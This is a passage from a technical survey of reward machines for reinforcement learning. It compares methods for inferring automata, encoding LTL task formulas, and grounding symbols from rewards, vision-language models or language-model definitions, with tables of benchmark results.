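Other methods search for the automaton directly, without matrices of probabilities, and most need the symbols in advance. Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a satisfiability solver, which looks for values that make a logical formula true. Parac and colleagues use inductive logic programming, which searches for a short set of logical rules that explains the examples. Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, start with a machine that stores the data, then merge its states.

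| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability solving | sequences of symbols | the smallest automaton that fits the constraints taken from them |
| Inductive logic programming | symbols, possibly noisy; the outcome of each episode; a maximum number of states | the best trade-off between short rules and unexplained episodes |
| State merging | symbols, observations, actions and rewards from a deterministic environment | the smallest correct machine, if the data are complete enough |
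| Gradient descent | raw observations and rewards; guesses of the numbers of states and symbols | nothing about the machine it finds |

Hasanbeig and colleagues' method uses a solver to search for an automaton with one state, then two, and so on until one fits the data. The data contain only sequences that occurred, so a single state that allows everything would always fit. To prevent this, the method lists every sequence of a chosen short length that the automaton allows but the data do not contain, forbids those sequences and searches again. A greater length gives a more exact automaton. Long episodes make the solver's formula too large, so the method cuts each episode into overlapping segments and keeps only the distinct ones.

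This method doesn't need rewards to find structure, which helps when rewards are very rare. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must complete several steps before scoring. The automaton guided exploration through those steps. Hasanbeig and colleagues report that their method needed about a hundredth of the training iterations that deep reinforcement learning alone required.

The logical rules of Parac and colleagues scale less well to longer tasks, at least when labels are noisy. When detections were correct 80% of the time, their agents learned to visit up to three locations in order. Performance began to fall at four locations and dropped sharply at five, because episodes that succeed without a detection error become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. The search took less than 1% of the running time on the simple office tasks, but 27% on average and up to 75% on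 the task with four locations.

The method also loses a guarantee by tolerating noise. Its predecessor, which had to explain every episode, provably reached a correct machine after finitely many steps. If the program may ignore some episodes for a penalty, it can switch forever between two machines that each explain half of the data. Parac and colleagues construct such a case, but the hundredth machine appears only after about 500 million further episodes.

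### Merging states

State merging begins with a tree that has one node for every sequence of symbols in the data. Suppose the running task has produced three episodes:

- door, with reward 0
- pickaxe, door, with rewards 0, +1
- door, pickaxe, door, with rewards 0, 0, +1

The tree has six nodes, counting the start. The algorithm first tries to merge the node after "door" with the start. This would also merge the nodes that follow them, and all their rewards agree, so the merge goes ahead. Next it tries to merge the node after "pickaxe" with the start. The door gives +1 from the node after "pickaxe" but 0 from the start, so these two nodes must stay separate. The node with reward +1 can't merge with either of them. The result has three states, q0, q1 and q2 of the original table.

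Without the first and third episodes, nothing would prevent merging "pickaxe" with the start, and the machine would reward the agent for going straight to the door. Wu and colleagues' guarantee therefore requires data that cover every state and transition and contain a conflict between any two histories that lead to different states. With such data, their method's running time is proportional to the size of the tree. Otherwise, it can grow with the cube of that size.

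They compared their program with two methods that translate the problem into another form. Hyde and Santos's method uses integer linear programming, which optimises whole-number variables under linear constraints. (*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* describes it as inductive logic programming, which has the same initials.) Abate and colleagues' method treats the machine state as the hidden state of a hidden Markov model and estimates its transition probabilities.

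| Grid | State merging | Integer linear programming | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3, three phases | 1.3 s | 5.3 s | 104 s |
| 4 × 4, four phases | 3.9 s | about 5,500 s | over 6,000 s |
| 5 × 5, five phases | 56.1 s | timed out | timed out |

State merging also worked on a 25 × 25 grid, where it took 412 seconds for 1,000 episodes and 4,175 seconds for 10,000. An agent using the resulting automaton learned the optimal policy.

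Wu and colleagues learn two machines because the smallest reward machine can leave out something that the policy needs, as in the earlier example of the button and the cookie. In their environment, the agent needs a key to enter one of the rooms, but the final reward depends only on whether it has been in that room, so the smallest reward machine doesn't track the key. Their second automaton, a transition machine, predicts the next observation, which requires recording whether the agent has the key. The policy receives the states of both machines.

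A neural reward machine trained only to predict rewards has the same weakness under partial observation, because its loss doesn't penalize forgetting the key. Separating the two kinds of memory also keeps the reward machine small. When Wu and colleagues learned the reward machine without information from the transition machine, it grew from 2 states to 218 on the smaller dataset.

### Learning from behaviour without labels or rewards

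An expert's behaviour can also reveal a machine. In the three-cell corridor, an expert in the middle cell goes left at the start and right after visiting the pickaxe. It sees the same image both times, so the machine must have been in two different states. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) collects such pairs of histories and gives them to a satisfiability solver as constraints. The method needs the symbols but no rewards.

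They call two machines policy-equivalent if their optimal policies choose actions with the same probabilities after every possible history. No amount of expert behaviour can distinguish such machines, even if they would give different rewards for sequences that the environment never produces.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, also remove the need to supply symbols. The solver assigns a symbol to each grid cell while it finds the machine's transitions. In one test, an expert patrolled four rooms in order on a 4 × 4 grid. The solver found 36 solutions, all with the same machine and the same grouping of cells but different names. The method fixes the name of one state and one symbol, which leaves 6 ways to name the other states and 6 ways to name the other symbols.

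Shehab and colleagues prove that histories up to a certain length are enough to reveal any disagreement between the true machine and a candidate. If the two machines run side by side in an environment with |S| cells, and each has at most u states, there are at most |S| · u² combinations of cell and machine states. A history longer than this must repeat a combination, and cutting out the loop between the two occurrences leaves both machines in the same final states. Any disagreement therefore also appears in a shorter history.

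For 16 cells and four states, the bound is 256 steps, far more than the method can process. Histories of nine steps were enough in the patrol test, but they produced 414 million pairs and took up 25 gigabytes. A second version uses only pairs that split the remaining candidates roughly in half, so that each answer can eliminate about half of them. It needed 292,000 pairs and half as much time, and 96.6% of its runs reached the correct set of solutions within 13 steps.

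The method requires more than "raw state trajectories". It assumes that the expert's exact action probabilities after each history are known, although Shehab and colleagues suggest estimating them from recorded behaviour. It also treats every cell as a separate item with its own symbol. A camera image that differs from all earlier ones would therefore count as a new state, and the solver could not use what it had learned about the earlier images to determine which symbol the new one shows. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, avoid separate labels by writing formulas about the observation on the machine's transitions.

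## One symbol grounder for many tasks

A state's number has meaning only within its own machine. In the running task, q1 means that the agent has the pickaxe and still needs the door. In a machine for "gem, then lava", q1 means that the agent has the gem and should now walk into the lava. A policy that receives the one-hot vector for q1 cannot tell these situations apart, and the vector for a machine with more states would be too long for the policy's input. In *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) note that traditional translations from formulas to automata identify states only by such numbers.

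To follow new instructions without retraining, an agent needs a description of the remaining task in terms that all tasks share. The symbol grounder is easier to reuse because a pickaxe looks the same in every task, so one grounder can serve all tasks and learn from all of them.

### Rewriting the formula

Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, give the policy the formula itself. After each step, a procedure called progression rewrites the formula into one that describes what the agent still has to do. It follows four rules:

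- A symbol becomes "true" if it holds at this step and "false" otherwise.
- In a formula with "not", "and" or "or", progression rewrites each part separately.
- "Next φ", an operator that the running task does not use, becomes φ.
- For "until", prog(φ U ψ) = prog(ψ) ∨ (prog(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)), where ∨ stands for "or".

Let φ₀ be the whole running task, ¬lava U (pickaxe ∧ (¬lava U door)), and let φ₁ be its inner part, ¬lava U door. When the agent steps onto the pickaxe, "pickaxe" becomes true. In φ₁, "door" becomes false and "not lava" becomes true, so φ₁ is unchanged. The right-hand side of φ₀ therefore becomes φ₁, and the rule for "until" gives φ₁ ∨ φ₀, which simplifies to φ₁, as in the hand translation in the first section. The other cases work the same way.

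| Current formula | pickaxe | door | lava | empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₀ | φ₁ | φ₀ | false | φ₀ |
| φ₁ | φ₁ | true | false | φ₁ |

This is the transition table of the running machine, with descriptions in place of the names q0 to q3. Vaezipoor and colleagues run a formula simplifier after every step, because otherwise each further pickaxe would add another redundant copy of φ₁.

The agent receives +1 when the formula becomes true and −1 when it becomes false. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that a policy given only the current observation and formula can achieve the same expected return as one given the whole history. Progression also needs no automaton. The program computes each new formula only when the agent reaches it.

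A policy network needs a fixed number of inputs, but formulas vary in length. *LTL2Action* therefore uses a graph neural network to turn each formula into a fixed-size vector. It represents the formula as a tree, with operators at the inner nodes and symbols at the leaves. Each node starts with a vector for its operator or symbol and repeatedly updates it using its children's vectors. After several rounds, the root's vector represents the whole formula. The network uses separate weights for left and right branches because "lava until door" and "door until lava" are different tasks.

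An agent learns slowly when it must learn to read formulas and to move around at the same time. Vaezipoor and colleagues therefore pretrain the formula encoder in LTLBootcamp, the toy environment where each action produces a symbol and the agent must satisfy the formula in as few steps as possible.

They tested the agent on a 7 × 7 grid of letters. Its average return was 0.97 on avoidance tasks like those in training and 0.99 on sequences up to twice as long. A recurrent policy that received the original formula, without progression, averaged 0.32 and −0.03.

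### Looking beyond the next subgoal

A simpler approach gives the policy only the next subgoal. Vaezipoor and colleagues show how this can fail, using an example with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. Both rooms contain a blue square, but one also has a red square and the other a green one. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green". A policy given only "go to blue" picks the right room half the time.

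Such policies, known as myopic, can generalise well when no early choice rules out a later one. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) reports that its myopic method generalised substantially better than the baselines tested. The paper suggests that the difficulty comes from the number of possible symbol combinations, not the structure of the formulas.

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) gives the policy a complete plan. In q0 of the running task, the plan is to reach the pickaxe while avoiding lava, then reach the door while avoiding lava. The policy trains on random plans of this kind, without formulas. To carry out a formula, the program builds the formula's automaton, lists the paths from the current state to success, and turns each path into a plan. It then selects a plan using the policy's value function, which estimates the return from following each one. For "visit a and b", it can choose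 the order that is quicker from the agent's position.

*DeepLTL* uses Büchi automata, which accept an infinite sequence if it takes the automaton through an accepting state infinitely often. It can therefore handle "keep visiting blue and green forever". In *LTL2Action*, an agent never receives a reward for this task because the formula never progresses to true. On 16 complex tasks that an agent can finish, Jackermeier and Abate report success rates between 0.86 and 1.00 for *DeepLTL* and between 0.07 and 1.00 for *LTL2Action*.

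However, the list of paths can become very long. A task that allows twelve items in any order has 479 million possible orders. In tests by Abate and colleagues, *DeepLTL* failed to produce an action within ten minutes on several families of tasks, including one whose automata averaged 1,072 states. Their own method, SemLTL, built about seven states per task in that family and succeeded on 91% of the tasks, compared with 12% for *LTL2Action*.

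SemLTL labels each automaton state with the formulas that remain, and builds a state only when the agent reaches it. For tasks with a definite end, it tracks the same formula as *LTL2Action* and differs only in how it turns the formula into numbers. One of these numbers is based on trueness. To compute trueness, SemLTL replaces each part of the formula that contains a time operator with a true-or-false variable, then calculates the share of combinations that make the formula true. "Eventually a, and eventually b" has a trueness of 1/4. After a, only "eventually b" remains, with a trueness of 1/2, so the policy's input lists a gain of 1/4 for a. A second group of numbers describes which symbols will matter after the next one. Without this second group, the agent succeeded only half the time on a task much like the one with locking doors.

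*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) keeps the automaton but describes each transition with a Boolean formula, whereas *DeepLTL* lists the combinations of symbols.

### Turning a whole automaton into a vector

A graph network can also take the automaton directly as input. Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, partly because automata can express some tasks that LTL cannot. After each step, they move the automaton's starting state forward and remove whatever the agent no longer needs. They keep a task with several independent parts as a collection of small automata, which avoids multiplying the number of states.

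Yalcinkaya and colleagues had no natural way to pick a "typical" automaton for pretraining, so they start with a chain of steps, each with something to reach and something to avoid, and redirect a few transitions at random. In the letter grid, policies with a pretrained and frozen encoder completed over 95% of such tasks, while policies without pretraining barely learned.

These vectors came with no guarantee that two different tasks would get different ones. Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a distance between automata:

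d(A, B) = max over symbols x of ( |r(A, x) − r(B, x)| + γ d(A_x, B_x) ).

Here r(A, x) is the reward that A gives for x, and A_x is what remains of A afterwards. The distance d is the largest discounted difference in reward between the two automata over any sequence of symbols given to both. It is zero exactly when they give the same rewards on every sequence, which means they describe the same task. Training pushes the distance between the two automata's vectors towards d. Yalcinkaya and colleagues prove that at the optimum of this training, two automata have the same vector if and only if they represent the same task, and that a policy using the vectors can then do as well as one using the automata.

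The proof assumes a finite set of automata whose success and failure states are absorbing, an encoder large enough to separate them all, and training that reaches the optimum. In a test with sampled automata of up to 20 states, twice the maximum in training, no two different tasks shared a vector.

Separate vectors are enough for the theorem because a sufficiently flexible policy could memorise a behaviour for each one. Random vectors would also work, as long as they were all different. Generalising to a new task requires similar tasks to have similar vectors, which the distance encourages but the theorem does not cover. The paper also proves that learning over many automata needs a number of steps polynomial in the number of automata, which can be huge. With four symbols and ten states, two of them final, there are 10³² possible transition tables, although many describe the same task.

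### Learning without the true symbols

All of these methods assume a correct labelling function. Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Encoding formulas as deep networks*, had already built an agent that works without one. They train a small recurrent network for each operator and each symbol, then connect copies of them in the shape of the formula's tree. Each network receives features of the agent's surroundings and its parent's previous state, and passes its own new state up to its parent. The root network determines the action. The agent isn't given labels for gems, but the "gem" network appears in every formula that mentions them, so the rewards push it towards recognising them.

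In a Minecraft-like world, this agent carried out 67% of new formulas with up to 10 operators and symbols, and 57% of those with 15 to 20. In a simpler test without a map, these figures were 90% and 39%. Kuo and colleagues point out that when an episode fails, one cannot tell from the reward whether the fault lies with the "gem" network, the "until" network or the way they exchange information.

Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, separate these jobs. Progression supplies the meaning of "until", so the rewards only have to teach the symbols and the movements. Their agent has four networks:

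- a symbol grounder, which turns the image into symbol probabilities,
- an image encoder, which extracts features for the policy,
- a formula encoder, which is the graph network from *LTL2Action*,
- and a policy network with a value function, which receives the outputs of both encoders.

While the agent acts, the program progresses the formula with the grounder's most likely symbol, so it doesn't use a neural reward machine or maintain a belief over states.

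The program uses the machines only to train the grounder, by replaying stored episodes and backpropagating the reward-prediction loss. Each training formula has its own machine with its own matrices, but all the machines share one grounder, so training on a prediction error from one task can improve the symbols for all of them.

To build a machine, the program translates the formula into an automaton with rewards of +1, −1 and 0, as in the running task. This translation is too slow to run during training, so Pannacci and colleagues fix a set of 10,000 formulas and compute their automata in advance.

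The agent needs no automaton for a new task, which is important when the task is large. An automaton for four independent sequences of five items can require 6⁴ = 1,296 states, since each sequence has six stages of progress. With twelve sequences, it can require about 2.2 billion. Progression can still follow such a task by keeping what remains of each sequence.

The program's episode filter keeps only episodes with a nonzero reward or an evident grounding error. It checks each episode with the current grounder, so it may discard one that would have exposed a mistake the grounder makes later.

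The formula encoder is trained for 10 million steps in LTLBootcamp and then frozen. Pannacci and colleagues suggest that freezing helps because early feedback from the untrained parts of the agent would partly ruin what the encoder has learned. In their comparison with known symbols, some avoidance runs without pretraining had not converged after 20 million steps, while all the pretrained agents were close to converging within 5 million.

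### Why a second task can replace dense reward

Suppose object A is the pickaxe and object B is the door, but the grounder gives each object a probability of 0.5 for either name. The first task is to visit the pickaxe and the door in any order. The agent visits A, then B, and receives +1. The machine gave this reward a probability of 0.5, because the task succeeds whenever the two names differ. Given the reward, A is still equally likely to be the pickaxe or the door, so the gradient on its name is zero. Dense reward would not remove this ambiguity either.

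Now the agent gets the running task, which requires the pickaxe first. It again visits A, then B, and receives a reward of +1. Only one naming allows this, so the posterior probability that A is the pickaxe is 1, and the gradient on that logit is −0.5. If the grounder had been 99% sure of the wrong names, the gradient would have been −0.99.

An agent with the wrong names may never take that route. It would go to B first, believing it to be the pickaxe, and then to A. The formula would become true according to the grounder, but the environment would give no reward. The filter keeps this kind of episode, and training on it lowers the probability of the swapped names.

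Short tasks also help because their rewards can replace human labels. When "eventually pickaxe" first gives +1, the current image must show a pickaxe and none of the earlier ones can. Even an agent that moves at random often earns this reward. With five such tasks, one for each of five symbols, only the correct naming of the symbols fits the rewards. The training formulas in the 2026 study range from single items to long combinations, so the grounder can use the easy ones to learn symbols needed for the hard ones.

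This explains how sparse rewards can be enough, but Pannacci and colleagues did not test how many tasks the grounder needs or whether a set of only long tasks would work.

### Results in two environments

The first environment is a 7 × 7 grid with two copies each of a pickaxe, lava, a door, an apple and an egg. Their positions change in every episode, so the grounder cannot memorise their locations as it could in the earlier single-task experiments. The second, FlatWorld, is a plane with randomly placed coloured circles, where the agent controls its own velocity.

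"Ordered" tasks consist of one or more sequences of items, which the agent can pursue in parallel. Some steps accept either of two items. "Avoidance" tasks also have one symbol that the agent must avoid until it finishes the task. The running task is an avoidance task with one sequence of two items.

The tables give average returns over five training runs, with 1,000 test episodes each. A return of 1 means success in every episode. Ordered tasks can't fail irreversibly, so their return is the success rate. For avoidance tasks, it is the success rate minus the failure rate. The "known symbols" agent uses the true labelling function and sets the upper bound.

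| Grid-world tasks | Sequences | Items in each | Learned symbols | Kuo and colleagues | Known symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered, as in training | 1–4 | 1–5 | 1.000 | 0.951 | 1.000 |
| Ordered, longer | 1–4 | 15 | 0.999 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
| Ordered, more sequences | 12 | 1–5 | 1.000 | 0.842 | 1.000 |
| Avoidance, as in training | 1–2 | 1–3 | 0.990 | 0.031 | 0.992 |
| Avoidance, longer | 1–2 | 5 | 0.767 | −0.016 | 0.745 |
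| Avoidance, more sequences | 3 | 1–3 | 0.962 | −0.012 | 0.964 |

In the grid world, an agent that has to learn the symbols does almost as well as one that is given them. The grounder converges within a million steps, or 5% of the training run, so the policy trains on nearly correct symbols for the rest of the run. On longer avoidance tasks, both agents' performance drops by about a quarter, so the difficulty must come from the policy or the formula encoder. The agent with learned symbols does slightly better on these tasks, but with five runs the difference could easily be chance.

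Kuo and colleagues' agent is also slower when it succeeds. On ordered tasks like those in training, its discounted return corresponds to finishing in about 28 steps, compared with about 12 for the other two agents.

This baseline has a harder learning problem, because it must learn what the operators mean from the same rewards it uses to learn to see and move. The new method gets progression, the automata and 10 million steps of pretraining. In their original work, Kuo and colleagues also gave small rewards along the way and started with short formulas. The comparison supports the new method as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of the neural reward machines.

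| FlatWorld tasks | Sequences | Items in each | Learned symbols | Kuo and colleagues | Known symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered, as in training | 1 | 1–3 | 0.999 | 0.903 | 0.999 |
| Ordered, longer | 1 | 4 | 0.991 | 0.805 | 0.998 |
| Ordered, more sequences | 2 | 1–3 | 0.930 | 0.138 | 0.983 |
| Avoidance, as in training | 1 | 1–2 | −0.008 | −0.012 | 0.002 |
| Avoidance, longer | 1 | 3 | −0.207 | −0.250 | −0.175 |
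| Avoidance, more sequences | 2 | 1–2 | −0.185 | −0.299 | −0.152 |

In FlatWorld, the grounder is over 95% accurate but does not reach 100% on the ordered tasks, because it is hard to see whether the agent is just inside or just outside a circle. If errors occurred at random in 5% of steps, about two thirds of 20-step episodes would contain at least one. The agent still completes 99.9% of the basic ordered tasks, so most errors must do little harm. An agent at the edge of the circle it is heading for will usually be inside a moment later. With two sequences, the gap to the known-symbol agent grows to five percentage points.

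Every method fails on avoidance in FlatWorld, even the one with known symbols, so learning the symbols is not enough to learn the task. The grounder still passes 95% accuracy there, because even a bad policy runs into forbidden circles and collects penalties that the grounder can learn from.

Unlike the agents in the sparse single-task experiments, the new method's agent does not simply stay where it is safe on the basic avoidance tasks. Its return is near zero, at −0.008 without discounting and −0.059 with it. Discounting can make the total more negative only if some successes came later than the failures and lost more of their value. These two returns mean that the agent succeeded in at least 5% of episodes and failed in slightly more.

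### Where the method stops

The method assumes that exactly one symbol holds at a time, so Pannacci and colleagues kept the circles in FlatWorld from overlapping. They note that a designer can treat each combination of propositions as a new symbol, but every machine would then need many more transition matrices.

All the symbols also depend on where the agent is. In the grid world, the program shifts the image so that the agent's cell is always in the centre, so the grounder never has to search for the relevant object. Noisy images and symbols such as "the drawer is open" or "the robot is holding a cup" would be harder tests. Pannacci and colleagues leave both to future work.

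The formulas must be co-safe, meaning that a finite sequence of steps can show that the agent has satisfied them. "Always avoid lava" is not co-safe over an infinite sequence, because the agent could still step in lava later. The avoidance tasks therefore lift the ban once the agent has finished. Co-safe formulas cannot express tasks that repeat forever, which *DeepLTL* and SemLTL can handle.

Building automata also limits training, because the grounder can't learn from tasks whose automata are too large to build, though the agent can still attempt them. This may not matter much when the set of symbols is fixed, since the grounder can learn them all from small tasks.

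A more basic difficulty is that giving rewards requires checking whether the agent has satisfied each of 10,000 formulas. In these experiments the simulator does this with the true labelling function, which the agent can't see. Anyone who can build such a simulator could also use its labels to train the grounder directly. The method is more useful where a person or a sensor can judge the outcome of a task but can't label every image. Judging 10,000 different tasks that way would take a lot of work.

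## Other ways to obtain the symbols

Training a symbol grounder on rewards is worthwhile only if the symbols are hard to get any other way. Three alternatives appeared in 2026. Symbolic Reward Machines replace the symbols with inequalities on the observation. RM-VLM gets the symbols from a vision-language model. GRAIL starts with a language model's rough definitions of the symbols and refines them with rewards.

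### Formulas in place of symbols

Suppose the agent in the running task observes its own coordinates, and the pickaxe's cell covers x from 1 to 2 and y from 4 to 5. The machine then doesn't need a "pickaxe" symbol, because the transition from q0 to q1 can use the condition "1 ≤ x < 2 and 4 ≤ y < 5". Krug and Neider call such a condition a guard, and a machine with guards a Symbolic Reward Machine. Their guards combine linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". Each observation must still lead to exactly one next state.

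The first algorithm, QSRM, learns a policy for a machine that the user supplies. It works like Q-learning for reward machines, and the two methods produced identical results when run with the same random seeds. QSRM doesn't require changes to the environment, but the user still has to know where the pickaxe is.

The second algorithm, LSRM, also learns the machine:

1. Start with a machine that has a single state.
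2. Train a policy with QSRM, and compare the machine's reward with the environment's at every step.
3. When the two differ, store the episode as a counterexample.
4. Use a solver to find the smallest machine that reproduces every reward in the stored episodes.
5. Discard the old Q-learning estimates and return to step 2.

In one version of LSRM, the user supplies the possible guards. In the other, the user supplies only a template and the number of guards per state. The template is a box with a lower and an upper bound for each number in the observation, and the solver sets these bounds. A guard can also cover everything outside a box.

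In the three-cell corridor, let x be 0 at the pickaxe, 1 in the middle and 2 at the door. In the first episode, the agent visits the pickaxe and then the door, and receives +1. A machine with one state and a box around x = 2 can reproduce this reward. In the next episode, the agent goes straight to the door and receives 0. The same observation has now produced two different rewards, so the machine needs a second state. The solver may place the transition to this state in the middle cell, which the agent crossed on its way from the pickaxe to the door. An episode that goes door, middle, door without a reward rules out that placement.

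LSRM with templates therefore still learns the symbols from rewards, and it needs varied experience for the same reason as a neural reward machine.

Krug and Neider tested the algorithms in an office grid of 15 by 11 cells, a continuous version of that office, and a modified Mountain Car problem. The car had to climb the right-hand mountain, nearly stop in the valley, then climb the left-hand mountain. In the grid, LSRM learned optimal policies, and its machines gave the correct reward in every episode that could occur. In the continuous environments, its policies were good but not optimal. Agents given the correct machine from the start also fell short of optimal, so learning the machine was not the only difficulty. For one office, the edges of the learned box were within about 0.002 of the true ones.

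Krug and Neider prove that LSRM eventually finds an equivalent machine if the guards can express the task and the agent observes every possible sequence infinitely often. The proof also needs reliable rewards, because the solver has to fit every stored episode exactly.

Each observation in these tests consisted of a few numbers with clear meanings. A box over two coordinates has four bounds, whereas a box over a 64 by 64 colour image has 24,576. A box also limits each pixel separately, so it cannot express that the agent and the pickaxe are in the same cell, wherever that cell is.

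Even with coordinates, a box fails if the pickaxe moves, because the agent's x and y must then equal the pickaxe's. A box cannot express this condition, but linear arithmetic can, so a user could supply a template that compares coordinates. Pixels have no comparably simple formula, so a neural network is a better choice for them.

### Labels from a vision-language model

A vision-language model may already recognise a pickaxe or a door from its training data. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, use such a model to label images and a language model to write the reward machine. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, does both jobs. The pipeline has five steps:

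1. The language model reads the descriptions of all tasks in an environment and writes a shared list of propositions, such as "the drawer is open".
2. It splits each task into independent parts and writes a small machine for each, and a program combines them.
3. The vision-language model marks where each proposition holds in a set of recorded episodes.
4. A small neural network learns to reproduce these labels.
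5. A program uses the labels to compute a belief over machine states and a reward, and the policy learns from both.

Step 4 is necessary because the large model is slow. Labelling the 46,890 images in the smallest dataset took about 30 GPU-hours, or 2.3 seconds per image. At that rate, labelling the 10 million steps of one online training run would take about 6,400 GPU-hours.

The language model wrote a correct machine in 114 of 120 attempts. The other six machines were malformed, for example because they had two possible next states. When an expert supplied the propositions, all 120 attempts succeeded. The model failed all 30 attempts at three robot tasks when it had to write one machine for the whole task instead of splitting the task up.

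The prompts contain a good deal of expert knowledge, such as the fact that a drawer must be unlocked before it can open. For one environment, they even include the transitions to failure that a strict order requires. The policies were then trained on expert-written machines, so their success rates don't measure the whole process of going from a sentence to a trained agent.

The three environments were a grid with a circle and a triangle in each of three colours; a robot arm with a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube; and a 3D room with coloured boxes and balls. The table gives mean success rates over five runs for policies trained on the recorded episodes. The baselines have no reward machine and either copy the recorded behaviour or use the vision-language model to judge the whole task.

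| Environment | Task | Best baseline | RM-VLM | RM-VLM with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Three triangles in order | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid | The same, repeatedly* | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid | All six objects, ordered by colour | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Grid | Three colours in order, no triangles | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Robot | Open the drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
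| Robot | Close and lock both | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Robot | Put the cube in the drawer | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Robot | The same, and open the window | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 3D room | Three boxes in order | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 3D room | All six objects, ordered by colour | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3D room | Three balls in order, no boxes | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 3D room | Ball, box, ball | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

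*Completed rounds, relative to the agent with true labels.

True labels made a large difference on only one of the twelve tasks. In the 3D room, the agent with true labels also failed about a quarter of the time on two tasks and more often on a third, so the labels were not the main problem there.

The machine helps because one image doesn't show what the agent has already done. For the task "reach a triangle, then a circle", Parac and Ardon had the vision-language model estimate progress from shuffled frames. The rank correlation between its estimates and the true order of the frames was 0.54. When they split each episode at the triangle and had the model estimate progress separately for each part, the correlation rose to 0.99.

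### When the labels are wrong

The labels were nearly perfect in the grid and the 3D room but poor for the robot's drawer and window. The model correctly judged whether the window was fully open in 59% of frames, less than the 64% it would have gotten right by always answering "no". Parac and Ardon tested only this model, and a stronger one might do better.

RM-VLM still opened both the drawer and the window in 98% of episodes. Its belief update accounts for how often each label is wrong, and its machine requires the window to be unlocked first, which the model recognised with 97% accuracy. With independent belief updating, the success rate was 49%, below the 60% from copying the recorded behaviour.

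Closing and locking both was harder, with a success rate of 53%. A different learning algorithm raised this to 92% using the same labels, so bad labels don't put a fixed limit on performance. That algorithm did worse on the two cube tasks, however.

The method still needs some human labels. Parac and Ardon measured the error rates by comparing the model's output with true labels on recorded episodes. In the grid and robot environments, each prompt also included one example image where the proposition held and one where it did not.

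The recordings also helped, because they contain far more progress than an untrained agent would make. In the grid, the recorded agent moved towards the next object in its task 70% of the time and otherwise acted at random. In the 3D room, it moved towards the next object 90% of the time.

Labelling took about 70 GPU-hours for the robot and 125 for the 3D room, while training one policy took 2.5 to 8.5 GPU-hours across the three environments. The labels can be reused for every task with the same propositions, which spreads the labelling computation over those tasks.

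### Refining a language model's definitions

A language model's definition of a symbol may be sensible in general but wrong for a particular environment. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards to adapt such definitions. Its agent follows logical rules, such as "move right if the player is left of a ladder", and has no reward machine. In Kangaroo, an Atari game with several platforms, this rule is useful only if "left of" also requires the player and the ladder to be on the same platform.

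The language model writes a short program that takes the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and returns a degree of truth from 0 to 1. A small neural network then learns the same kind of function. The network's loss combines the policy's reinforcement learning loss with a penalty for differing from the program's output, and the penalty can fade to zero during training.

The table gives average scores over three runs in versions of the games without enemies. Where there are two scores, they come from programs written by GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet.

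| Source of the definitions | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 3,683 | 983 |
| Language model only | 1,112 and 910 | 783 and 559 |
| Rewards only | 1,280 | 953 |
| Language model and rewards | 3,540 and 3,625 | 874 and 981 |

In Kangaroo, the agent needed both sources to come close to the expert's definitions. In Seaquest, rewards alone were nearly enough.

Some learned definitions were still wrong. One definition of "left of the ladder" responded to a ladder on a different platform. In the full Kangaroo game, the version using Claude had the highest score but reached the goal only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 for the expert's definitions.

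GRAIL reads the objects' types and positions from the game's memory instead of learning to recognise them in images, so it cannot replace the symbol grounder in a neural reward machine. Its combined loss could help train the grounder, though. In the task "visit the pickaxe and the door", rewards alone cannot determine which object is the pickaxe and which is the door. Labels from a vision-language model could, even if only a majority of them were correct.

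### Which source suits which task

The table compares the methods. For Symbolic Reward Machines, it describes LSRM with templates.

| Question | Neural reward machine | Symbolic Reward Machine | RM-VLM | GRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the automaton? | Usually a person | A solver | A language model, or an expert as in the policy tests | Nobody; a language model writes rules instead |
| What gives the symbols their meaning? | Rewards | Rewards | A vision-language model | A language model, then rewards |
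| How much experience do the symbols need? | Under 1 million steps in the many-task grid | Enough episodes to expose every wrong machine | 47,000 to 1 million recorded steps | 10 million steps |
| What happens when recognition is wrong? | The belief is wrong, but later rewards can correct the grounder | A wrong reward prediction triggers a new search | The belief and the training reward can both be wrong | The agent may score less, which can correct the definition |
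| Can a person check the result? | The automaton, yes; the grounder only by testing it on labelled images | Yes, by reading the inequalities | Yes, by reading the machine and comparing labels with images | Yes, by plotting each relation |

Some methods for learning the automaton fall between these columns. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* learns it from rewards, and Shehab and colleagues infer both the automaton and the labels from an expert's behaviour.

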